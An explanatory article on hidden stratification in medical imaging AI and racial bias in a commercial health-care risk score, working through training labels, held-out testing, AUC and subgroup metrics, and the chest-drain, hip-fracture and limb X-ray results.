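# Hidden stratification in medical imaging and racial bias in a health-care risk algorithm

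## How is a clinical prediction model trained, and how is it tested?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate something a doctor or health system wants to know, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease or how much care the patient will need next year. Developers build these models from the records of past patients, then test them on the records of other past patients. In autumn 2019, two research teams studying very different kinds of model showed that a model can do well on this test and still repeatedly fail particular patients.

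*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* appeared as a preprint in September 2019, and the full version is in the April 2020 proceedings of the ACM Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning. Its four authors, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Adelaide and Jared Dunnmon and Christopher Ré of Stanford, found that one labelled disease can contain several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled, and that a model that does well on average can do badly on one of them. They called this hidden stratification. In their most worrying example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs worked well on patients whom doctors had already treated and much worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

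In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 25 October 2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan analyzed the data behind a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The score predicted what each patient's care would cost, and less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected by the score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

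### Training data and labels

Training a clinical prediction model requires a large set of past cases (the training data), each paired with a recorded answer (the label). For chest X-rays, one widely used source is a collection from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) first released it in *ChestX-ray8*, with 108,948 images from 32,717 patients. Crowd workers are not qualified to label X-rays, so the team took the labels from radiologists' reports. Software searched the reports for the names of eight conditions, and hand-written rules removed negated and uncertain mentions. An X-ray whose report described the chest as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" would therefore not be labeled with any of those three conditions.

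Such a label records what a program extracted from a radiologist's report. Wang and colleagues checked the program against 2,435 reports from another collection, which human annotators had already labeled with findings. For pneumothorax, 90% of the program's labels were correct, and it identified 82% of the cases. But only 22 of the reports described a pneumothorax, so the program found about 18 and missed about four.

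Pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, occurs when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or wholly shrinks away. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that once the drain is in, the patient is at almost no risk from the pneumothorax. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but it is not in the NIH collection's schema, the set of labels its makers chose to record. A later version of the collection grew to 112,120 images and 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but still had no label for the drain.

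In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) used that larger version to train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that together turn an image into a probability for each condition. If y is the pneumothorax label (1 or 0) and p is the network's probability of pneumothorax, the penalty used in training is −log(p) when y is 1 and −log(1−p) when y is 0. On an image with the label 1, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The training procedure works through the images in small batches, and for each batch it slightly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that lowers the penalty.

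That formula uses only the label and the output. If the radiologist missed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), or the software misread the report, the label is wrong, and training pushes the network towards it as hard as it would towards a correct one. The formula also treats a missed pneumothorax in an untreated patient the same as one in a patient with a drain. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon make the same point about cancer in a plain-language account of their work, *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*. Doctors spend a disproportionate effort on learning to recognise a rare, aggressive type, but a model trained on a single "cancer" label gives that type no extra weight unless its developers add it.

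The risk score starts from insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to an insurer. Obermeyer and colleagues list its inputs as diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs over one year, along with the patient's age, sex and type of insurance. The manufacturer left race out. The label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Health systems use the score to fill care management programs, which offer extra nursing, appointments and coordination to patients with complex needs. They want to know which patients would benefit most, but no record contains that. They therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs have the most to gain, and the developers assume that spending rises with need. Spending is a proxy, a measurable label used in place of what one wants to know. The developers could have chosen another proxy, such as the number of a patient's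 active chronic conditions, which are long-lasting illnesses like high blood pressure, diabetes or heart failure. The label "the report mentions pneumothorax" is also a proxy, for "this lung has collapsed", though a much closer one. A proxy that is close on average can still be far off for some patients.

### The held-out test

A large network can nearly memorise its training cases, so good results on those cases are weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients. Developers therefore set some patients aside before training and publish the results on this held-out test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues put 70% of the images into training, 20% into the test set and 10% into a validation set, which developers use during training to choose between versions of the network. No patient appeared in more than one part.

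That last precaution matters because two scans of one person look alike, and a model can score well by exploiting the resemblance if one scan is used for training and the other for testing. *More slices, less truth*, a study of magnetic resonance images, compares the accuracy of published models. Accuracy is usually above 95% where researchers picked test images at random, and between 60% and 90% where no patient had images in both the training and test sets.

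Testing a model on held-out data can show whether it has merely memorised its training examples. It can't detect bad labels, because the test labels normally come from the same source as the training labels, such as the same set of reports processed by the same software, or the same billing records.

### Reading a test result

Most models return a number, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Suppose developers train a model to estimate the chance that a person has diabetes, using a doctor's diagnosis as the label, and set the threshold at 0.5. They test it on 100 people from two groups, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1. Assume also that everyone later has a blood test that establishes who really has diabetes.

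| Group | Score | Flagged? | People | Diagnosis on file (the label) | Diabetes by blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | yes | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| A | 0.1 | no | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | yes | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 0.1 | no | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| Both | | 30 flagged | 100 | 25 | 35 |

The developers do not have the last column, so they test the model against the diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 18 of the 25 people with a diagnosis, or 72%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 63 of 75, or 84%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 30, or 60%.

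Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 10,000 people, only 100 of whom have a diagnosis, it correctly flags 72 people and wrongly flags 1,584. Its positive predictive value drops to about 4%.

A score of 0.6 is well calibrated if 60% of the people who receive it have the label. Calibration across groups also requires that, at the same score, the average real outcome is the same in each group. In symbols, this is E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B], where R is the score, Y the outcome and E the average. The invented model meets this condition exactly. At a score of 0.6, 12 of 20 people in group A and 6 of 10 in group B have a diagnosis, which is 60% in both groups. At 0.1, the counts are 3 of 30 and 4 of 40, which is 10% in both.

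When the blood tests come back, they agree with the diagnoses in group A but reveal ten unrecorded cases in group B, where people may see a doctor less often. Among people with a score of 0.1, 10% of group A and 30% of group B have diabetes. Measured against the blood tests, the model's sensitivity is 57% (20 of 35) overall and 40% (8 of 20) in group B. Its positive predictive value rises to 67% because two of the apparent false positives did have diabetes. The model hasn't changed, but the first set of figures measured only its agreement with doctors' diagnoses, which is all that a test set containing only diagnoses can measure.

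In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues used an American national health survey that gives participants a blood test and also asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes. A model trained on the doctors' diagnoses underestimated the true risk in every group. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model's inputs included race and ethnicity. The researchers think unequal access to care is part of the reason.

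Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all change with the threshold. The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on any one threshold, because the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Suppose two patients with a pneumothorax score 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without one score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a case and a non-case, all but the pairing of 0.4 with 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 0.89 for pneumothorax.

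A model can have a high AUC even when most of its flags are wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of the same design as CheXNet on the same NIH collection. Its AUC, averaged over 14 findings, was 0.85, but only 36% of its flags were correct. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, though a threshold of 0.5 may then flag nobody. Something similar happened when the researchers tested their network on X-rays from Stanford Hospital without changing its thresholds. For edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, the AUC was still above 0.82, but sensitivity fell from 42% at the NIH to under 1% at Stanford, where the network detected one of 121 cases.

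The average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, across the ten findings that the researchers could compare. Networks seldom perform better on images from new hospitals. The labels probably explain the difference, since panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi images by consensus, while the NIH labels were text-mined from reports. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that some of the "false positives" at the NIH were real findings missing from the labels.

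### One figure for everyone

Measured against the diagnoses in the invented table, rather than the blood tests, the model's overall sensitivity was 72%. It was 80% in group A (12 of 15) and 60% in group B (6 of 10), so the overall figure is correct but describes neither group. Calibration was perfect across groups and did not reveal this gap.

An overall AUC is also an average across subsets of cases, weighted by their size. Suppose that nine in ten cases of a disease are easy to detect, and a model has an AUC of 0.95 when separating them from non-cases. On the remaining tenth, its scores are no better than guesses, with an AUC of 0.5. The overall AUC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, which would look good in most journals. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call held-out test results "falsely reassuring" because the larger subsets dominate the total.

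The remedy is to calculate the figures separately for each subgroup. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that every report give sensitivity and specificity by subgroup, with confidence intervals, alongside any overall AUC. The intervals matter because subgroups are small. With ten diagnosed people in group B, a single case changes the sensitivity by ten percentage points.

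Testing a model on a subgroup requires a record of which cases belong to it, as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* stresses. Hospitals often record a patient's age, sex and race, so anyone testing the model can choose to split the results by those. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers already have. Nobody can split the pneumothorax results by chest drain, for example, until someone who can read an X-ray has marked which test images show a drain.

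## What is hidden stratification, and what causes it?

The missing label for chest drains is an example of an incomplete schema. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that most medical datasets record only some of the distinctions that matter to a doctor. A dataset may have one label for lung cancer, although the tumours can be solid or partly see-through on a scan, and can lie near the centre of the lung or at its edge. The labelled category is called the superclass, and the kinds of case within it are its subclasses. Hidden stratification is the presence of subclasses missing from the schema that may affect how a model trains, how well it seems to perform, and what happens to patients.

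Radiologists usually know these hidden subclasses well. Some are different diseases with different outlooks, while others differ only in appearance. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give the example of fluid around the lung, which gathers at the base when the patient stands and spreads into a faint veil over the whole lung when the patient lies down. They took the term "hidden stratification" from genetics, where it describes unrecognised variation within a population.

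Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) put the idea in mathematical form in *No Subclass Left Behind*. Each image x has a recorded superclass y and an unrecorded subclass z. The subclass determines the superclass, since every aggressive cancer, for example, is a cancer. Ordinary training looks for the model with the highest average accuracy over all images. Training could instead look for the model with the highest accuracy on its worst subclass, which can produce a different model. Sohoni and colleagues also use "hidden stratification" to mean the uneven performance across subclasses. The 2020 conference definition is looser, because a dataset can meet it by containing unlabelled subclasses, even if no model fails on them.

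### Why the average conceals a bad subclass

Like an overall AUC, overall sensitivity is a weighted average. Each subclass's sensitivity (s) counts in proportion to its share of the true cases (w):

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … 

Suppose a test set contains 950 common, slow-growing cancers and 50 aggressive ones. A model finds 96% of the common cancers and 40% of the aggressive ones. Its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 40% = 93.2%, which looks respectable. Doubling the sensitivity for aggressive cancers to 80% would raise the overall sensitivity only to 95.2%.

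They could also reach 0.952 by finding 20 more of the common cancers, which would raise the sensitivity for those cancers from 0.96 to about 0.98. The two improved models would have the same overall sensitivity, although one finds 40 of the 50 aggressive cancers and the other finds 20. In a smaller test set, the improvement might not be visible. With 200 cancers, ten of them aggressive, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 0.932 is about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is larger than the 2-point improvement.

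Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give a similar hypothetical example. A doctor and a model each find 95% of cancers, but the 5% that the model misses could be all the aggressive ones.

### Imbalance, shift and spectrum effects

Several older ideas overlap with hidden stratification. Class imbalance is a shortage of one labelled category, such as 100 cancers among 10,000 scans. Developers can detect it by counting labels, but they can't count the members of an unlabelled subclass this way. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) credits Holte and colleagues with first observing imbalance inside a class, where cases form clusters of different sizes and the smaller ones are harder to learn. Jo and Japkowicz later argued that a shortage of one class harms performance mainly by creating such small clusters. This is close to hidden stratification but covers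 only the effect of subclass size, and subclasses of equal size can still differ greatly in difficulty.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the setting where people use it, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, study the kind in which the subgroups stay the same but their proportions change. Hidden stratification can occur without a shift. The invented model misses 60% of aggressive cancers even when the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. But hidden stratification makes a shift more dangerous. At a specialist hospital where 20% of cancers are aggressive, the model's overall sensitivity drops from 0.932 to 0.848, although its sensitivity for each kind of cancer stays the same.

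Epidemiologists have known about a related problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a diagnostic test will perform. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain this using a test that classifies patients by whether a measurement falls above or below a cut-off. Patients whose true value lies near the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify, so the test looks better when most of the people with the disease have severe disease. They prefer "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because tests normally perform differently in different kinds of patient.

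The differences can be large. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed the cervical smear tests of 1,781 women in a French study. Sensitivity was 70% among women attending for routine screening and 93% among women referred by doctors because of earlier abnormal smears. Specificity was 94% in the screening group and 60% in the referred group. Some of these differences arose because the people reading the slides knew the context and the woman's history. When pathologists read the slides without that information, sensitivity was 75% in the screening group and 89% in the referred group.

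Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list spectrum effects among similar problems, and the arithmetic is the same. But Elie and Coste could split their results by clinic because the study had recorded it, whereas in hidden stratification the subclasses are not recorded. The mix of cases also shapes a trained model, unlike a chemical test, because a subclass that is rare in the data has little influence on training as well as little weight in the test result.

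### Four proposed causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew on earlier machine learning research to propose four reasons why a model might do badly on a subclass: few examples, unreliable labels, subtle visual features and spurious correlates. Several of these can affect the same subclass.

Low prevalence matters because training reduces the total penalty over all images. If 50 of 1,000 cancers are aggressive, they have about a twentieth of the influence on how the network treats cancer at the start of training. That does no harm if the features that reveal common cancers also reveal aggressive ones. Where the two conflict, the network learns to favour the common cancers. Sohoni and colleagues proved that this effect can be severe, using a simple model that separates two classes with a straight line. In their example, as the rare subclass shrinks towards zero, ordinary training misclassifies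 almost all of it. Training that aimed at the worst subclass would find a different line that classifies almost all of it correctly, so the error comes from minimizing the total penalty, not from a lack of information in the data.

However, Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* that some small subclasses are very easy to classify, so developers should not assume that a model fails on every rare kind of case.

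Poor label quality means that the network learns from similar images with conflicting labels. Suppose a group of images all look alike and all show cancer, but 40% of them are labeled "no cancer". With the penalty that CheXNet's developers used, the average penalty for an output of p on these images is −0.6 log(p) − 0.4 log(1−p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A perfectly trained network would therefore give all these patients a score of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 would miss them all. Labels from hospital reports may well be less accurate for some subclasses than for others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make the labels worst for the least serious subclasses.

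Whether the damage stays within the mislabelled subclass depends on whether the network can distinguish that subclass from the others. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. They mislabelled only images from Fujifilm scanners, changing "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories. Fujifilm images made up 2.7% of the total and were easy for a network to recognise. Sensitivity fell from 92% to 75% on Fujifilm images and by less than one percentage point on images from the other two makes.

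They then did the same to a random third of the images, which a network had no way of recognising as a group. Sensitivity barely changed when they chose the threshold using correct labels, but dropped to about 83% in all three thirds when they used the faulty ones. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report a similar pattern. In eleven comparisons, they mislabelled a quarter of one patient group's positive cases, and found no significant loss of accuracy where a network could only weakly distinguish the groups.

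Subtle visual features can cause hidden stratification even when the labels are correct and the examples plentiful. A subclass is subtle when it looks more like another category than like its own, as a hairline fracture looks like intact bone. A model trained on such images does well on the obvious cases but less well on the subtle ones. Developers commonly shrink images before training, which can remove some of the little evidence that distinguishes a subtle subclass. Even with better training, error on the worst subclass cannot fall below what Sohoni and colleagues call inherent hardness, the lowest error that any model could achieve on it.

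Breast screening offers a likely example. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined networks that classify small regions of mammograms as normal or abnormal. The networks were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape, often without a visible lump. This remained true after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Architectural distortion is also fairly uncommon, so its subtlety may not fully explain the misses.

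The fourth proposed cause is a spurious correlate, an image feature that accompanies a diagnosis but is not part of the disease, such as a chest drain in a patient treated for pneumothorax. Suppose such a feature appears in 75% of images with a disease and 1% of images without it. If the feature is otherwise unrelated to what the image shows, a model that uses it correctly will multiply the odds of disease by 75 when it is present (0.75 ÷ 0.01) and by about 0.25 when it is absent (0.25 ÷ 0.99). For patients who have the disease but lack the feature, the model therefore counts its absence as evidence that they are healthy. Training produces this behavior because it makes predictions more accurate on average.

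A spurious correlate can also raise a model's overall score without making the model any worse on the remaining cases. In a public collection of skin photographs that Sohoni and colleagues used, 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them very easy to classify. Their network had an AUC of 0.957 overall and 0.922 without the patch images. When they counted only the benign cases that had needed a biopsy, it was 0.875. They also used the true subclass labels to train a version to do as well as possible on its worst subclass, and its AUC without the patch images was almost the same, at 0.923. So the patches probably didn't make the network worse on the other images, which were harder anyway, but they did raise the overall AUC.

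### The CIFAR-100 experiment

It is hard to change one of these causes in hospital images without changing the others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on CIFAR-100, a standard research dataset of 60,000 small photographs. It has 20 superclasses, each made up of five subclasses of equal size. The marine mammals, for example, include dolphins and whales. The researchers trained a network using only the superclass labels, so a dolphin and a whale had the same correct answer. They then used the subclass labels to measure the network's accuracy on each subclass.

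Accuracy varied widely within most superclasses. In the worst case, a subclass fell more than 30 percentage points below its superclass. Small groups of images always differ somewhat by chance, so the conference version of the paper includes a check that the 2019 preprint lacked. The researchers shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass, which produced random groups of the same size, and measured accuracy again. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average. If chance had caused the original differences, shuffling would have left the variance about the same.

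Low prevalence cannot explain these gaps, because every subclass had the same number of images. The researchers had not yet altered any labels, either. Some kinds of image were harder for the network to place in the right superclass, perhaps because they resembled images in another.

The researchers then picked two subclasses at random, dolphins and mountains, and damaged their training data in two ways. In one version they removed 75% of each subclass's training images. In the other they kept all the images but gave 25% of them a wrong superclass label, chosen at random.

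| | Original accuracy | 75% of images removed | 25% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% (−14) | 73% (−5) |
| Their superclass | 69% | 65% (−4) | 67% (−2) |
| Mountains | 90% | 71% (−19) | 73% (−17) |
| Their superclass | 87% | 82% (−5) | 82% (−5) |

The superclass figures moved so little because each is a weighted average of its subclasses. Dolphins are a fifth of their superclass in the test images, so a 14-point loss on dolphins lowers the superclass figure by only 2.8 points. The other four subclasses account for the rest of the 4-point drop. Before dolphins and mountains lost most of their training images, the network did better on each than on its superclass as a whole. Afterward, it did worse on each than on its superclass, by 11 points for mountains.

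Because only one thing changed each time, the experiment is good evidence that having few examples, or unreliable labels, can by itself make a model do badly on a subclass. The size of the effect is much less certain. The same amount of label noise lowered performance on mountains by 17 points and on dolphins by only 5, and the paper reports one figure for each condition, with no range across repeated training runs. The researchers did not vary subtlety or add a spurious correlate to the photographs, so evidence for those two causes has to come from elsewhere.

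Medical images also differ from these photographs in ways that affect the results. The wrong labels in CIFAR-100 were random, whereas radiologists are more likely to leave a finding out of a report than to name an arbitrary wrong one. Diseases also often range from mild to severe with no clear boundary, unlike the separate categories of dolphins and whales. In hospital data, the causes tend to occur together. A faint, uncommon type of fracture will have few training examples, be hard to see and be missing from some of the reports, so low sensitivity for such fractures could be due to any of these causes.

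## What did the X-ray experiments find, and have later tests agreed?

Hospital images rarely come with subclass labels, as the CIFAR-100 photographs did, so someone first has to work out which kinds of case a network handles badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* describes two ways for doctors to do this by hand, schema completion and error auditing, and an automatic search that groups similar images. The researchers tried schema completion on X-rays of hips and limbs, and error auditing on chest X-rays.

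### Schema completion and error auditing

In schema completion, a specialist lists the important subclasses before seeing the model's results, then labels the test images with those subclasses. The developers can then calculate sensitivity or AUC for each subclass. The training images can keep their old, broad labels, which saves a lot of work.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want radiology societies to write these lists, one for each common task. Each list would mark the "subsets of concern", where a model is likely to do badly and a mistake would be dangerous, and regulators would ask for results on those subsets. For example, the maker of a pneumothorax detector would have to show how well the detector finds cases without a chest drain. If the test set had too few of these cases, the company would collect more of them instead of more random X-rays.

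Schema completion works only if the specialist thinks of the right subclass. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon cite a 2017 study of skin cancer whose developers drew up a tree of more than 2,000 diagnoses. Even that tree had no category for the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin, and similar models have failed on photographs that show them. The developers also reported results for only three broad categories, because properly testing every branch would take more images than they had for training. A list of subclasses also goes out of date when a new treatment changes how patients look on a scan.

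In error auditing, a specialist compares the images that a model got wrong with those it got right, looking for kinds of cases that are more common among the errors. For example, patients lying down might make up 10% of the model's correct answers but half of its misses. The auditor can find such a pattern without having suspected it beforehand, but only if it is visible to a person and frequent enough to stand out in the number of images one person can review. A rare subclass that the model nearly always misses may account for only one or two errors. The audit also won't find cases where the model agrees with a wrong label, because those count as correct answers.

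### Hip fractures

The hip network, trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, had an AUC of 0.994. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled 643 fractures by where the bone had broken and how far the pieces had moved apart.

| Type of fracture | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| **By displacement** | | |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |
| Mild | 185 | 98.3% |
| Moderate | 192 | 100% |
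| Severe | 228 | 99.6% |
| **By location** | | |
| Subcapital (just below the ball of the joint) | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (where the neck meets the shaft) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subtrochanteric (at the top of the shaft) | 29 | 95.7% |

Sensitivity was significantly lower for subtle fractures and for cervical fractures than for fractures overall (p < 0.01). Both results depend on very few patients. The network missed about four subtle fractures and about seven cervical ones, some possibly in the same patients. These counts are approximate because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the listed cases. For subtle fractures, 34 out of 38 would be 89.5%, and 35 out of 38 would be 92.1%. If the network found 34 of the 38, its true sensitivity for subtle fractures could plausibly be between about 75% and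 97%.

The researchers interpreted the cervical result as a sign that rarity hurts performance, since cervical fractures were only 13% of the total. The table provides limited support for that explanation. Subtrochanteric fractures were even rarer, and the network detected a larger share of them, though 29 cases are too few to conclude much. The appearance of a break through the neck of the bone may matter more than the number of training examples.

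The AUCs for subtle and cervical fractures did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. Sensitivity can drop while the AUC barely changes. If the threshold is 0.6, for example, a subtle fracture that scores 0.5 counts as a miss, but it still ranks above every intact hip that scores below 0.5, which may be nearly all of them. So the network could mostly tell these fractures from intact hips, and the misses resulted from where the developers had set the threshold. At a threshold low enough to raise false alarms on half of the intact hips, the network found practically all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones. No emergency department would accept that many false alarms, but lowering the threshold by less might have caught some of the missed fractures.

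### Limb X-rays

MURA is a public collection of limb X-rays that radiologists labelled only "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work. "Abnormal" covers anything from a bone tumour to a steel plate. The researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on another 714. For an earlier study, a radiologist had already reviewed the collection and recorded what was wrong in each case and how often the original labels had marked such problems as abnormal. The fracture AUC in the table comes from the 2019 preprint of *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

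| Finding | Prevalence | Share the original label caught | Network's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalwork | 11% | 85% | 0.98 |
| Fracture | 30% | 92% | 0.86 |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 0.76 |
| All abnormal cases | | | 0.91 |

Rarity cannot explain this pattern, because the network did best on the rarest finding and worst on the most common. Degenerative joint disease, the wear and tear of ageing joints, had poor labels and is also hard to see, so either could explain its low AUC. The comparison between metalwork and fractures is more informative, because metalwork had fewer examples and less complete labels, yet the network detected it far better. Metal is much denser than bone and shows up on an X-ray as a bright, sharp-edged shape, while a fracture can be a faint line.

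The AUC for degenerative disease was 15 points below the overall AUC, the largest shortfall in any of the three medical datasets. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter to patients. Worn joints seldom surprise the doctor or the patient, and they don't cause sudden complications. That is probably also why so many of them were labelled "normal". The labellers seem to have used "abnormal" to mean something closer to "abnormal enough to report", and a network trained on their labels would learn to call many worn joints normal too.

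### Chest drains

For the chest X-rays, the researchers used a published reproduction of CheXNet, trained on the NIH collection. While auditing the network's errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. To measure this, Oakden-Rayner did a small schema completion, labelling the pneumothorax cases in the test set as having a drain or not.

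| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity when specificity is 50% | 99% | 85% | 94% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% | |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so someone had already found and treated them, and a doctor would learn nothing from an alert. A detector is useful when a patient arrives short of breath and nobody has yet noticed the collapsed lung, which means the X-ray shows no drain. A hospital that bought this network because of its overall AUC would be judging it mostly by its performance on patients who didn't need it. The network missed 15% of the undrained cases even at a threshold so low that it raised false alarms for half of the patients without a pneumothorax.

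The results fit the explanation that the network had learned to recognise drains, but undrained cases differ in other ways too. Small, untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have widened the gap in performance. To isolate the effect of the drain, they would have needed to compare pneumothoraces of the same size with and without one. The cause makes little difference to a hospital choosing a detector, since the network does badly on the patients who need it regardless, but it matters a good deal to a developer, because breaking the link between drains and the diagnosis would not make a small pneumothorax easier to see.

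The published figures also don't quite fit together. If both kinds of pneumothorax are compared with the same set of non-cases, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.906

The reported figure is 0.87, and rounding can explain only about 0.01 of the difference. The same weights also give a sensitivity of 96% instead of the reported 94%. Both sets of figures would fit if a little over 60% of the cases had drains. They could also fit if the researchers had compared each subclass with a different set of non-cases. In that case, part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 might come from differences between those sets. The paper does not specify which non-cases went with which subclass, so readers cannot tell from it why the figures don't match.

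The difference in positive predictive value is weaker evidence than it looks. This measure falls when true cases are scarce, and by the paper's count, cases with drains outnumbered those without by four to one. If the network had found the same share of both kinds, and both calculations used the same false alarms, a positive predictive value of 90% for the drained cases would correspond to 69% for the undrained ones. On those assumptions, most of the drop to 60% would come from the smaller number of undrained cases.

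### A commercial detector with 124 labels

The Sydney company Annalise.ai sells software that checks a chest X-ray for 124 findings, including chest drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, tested it on 2,557 X-ray studies from an Australian radiology company and a public American collection. Three chest radiologists labelled each study and could consult the patient's earlier and later images and any CT scans, so their labels are much more reliable than ones a program extracts from reports.

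The researchers separated simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest. They also picked out patients without a drain, air under the skin, or broken bones, which often accompany a pneumothorax and might serve as a shortcut. The last subgroup was patients who were not fully upright, in whom a pneumothorax is harder to see.

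| Patients | Simple: cases | Simple: AUC | Tension: cases | Tension: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

Seah and colleagues concluded that the software was non-inferior in every subgroup, meaning that its AUC was not worse by more than a set margin of 0.05. That margin is generous for software this accurate. At an AUC of 0.981, the software ranks a case below a non-case in 1.9% of pairs. At 0.931, it would do so in 6.9% of pairs, more than three times as often, and a subgroup with an AUC only slightly above 0.931 could still pass.

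For simple pneumothorax without a drain, the AUC was slightly higher than for the full test set, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.002 worse to 0.011 better, so the choice of margin hardly matters. The CheXNet reproduction, by contrast, found a 17-point gap between drained and undrained cases. The margin matters more for patients who were not upright, whose AUC could have been as much as 0.030 worse than for the full test set. These comparisons also slightly understate any shortfall, because the full test set includes the subgroup.

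As in the hip study, though, an AUC is not enough. The researchers did not report sensitivity by subgroup at the threshold the product uses. In the hip study, the AUCs for subtle and cervical fractures were also statistically indistinguishable from the overall figure, yet the network missed these fractures at about five times its usual rate. The choice of non-cases may also have helped the software. To calculate each subgroup's AUC, the researchers kept only the patients in that subgroup, so the "no drain" result leaves out about 170 people who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Software that treated a drain as a sign of pneumothorax would tend to give false alarms for these patients, which would count in the overall AUC but not in the AUC for patients without drains.

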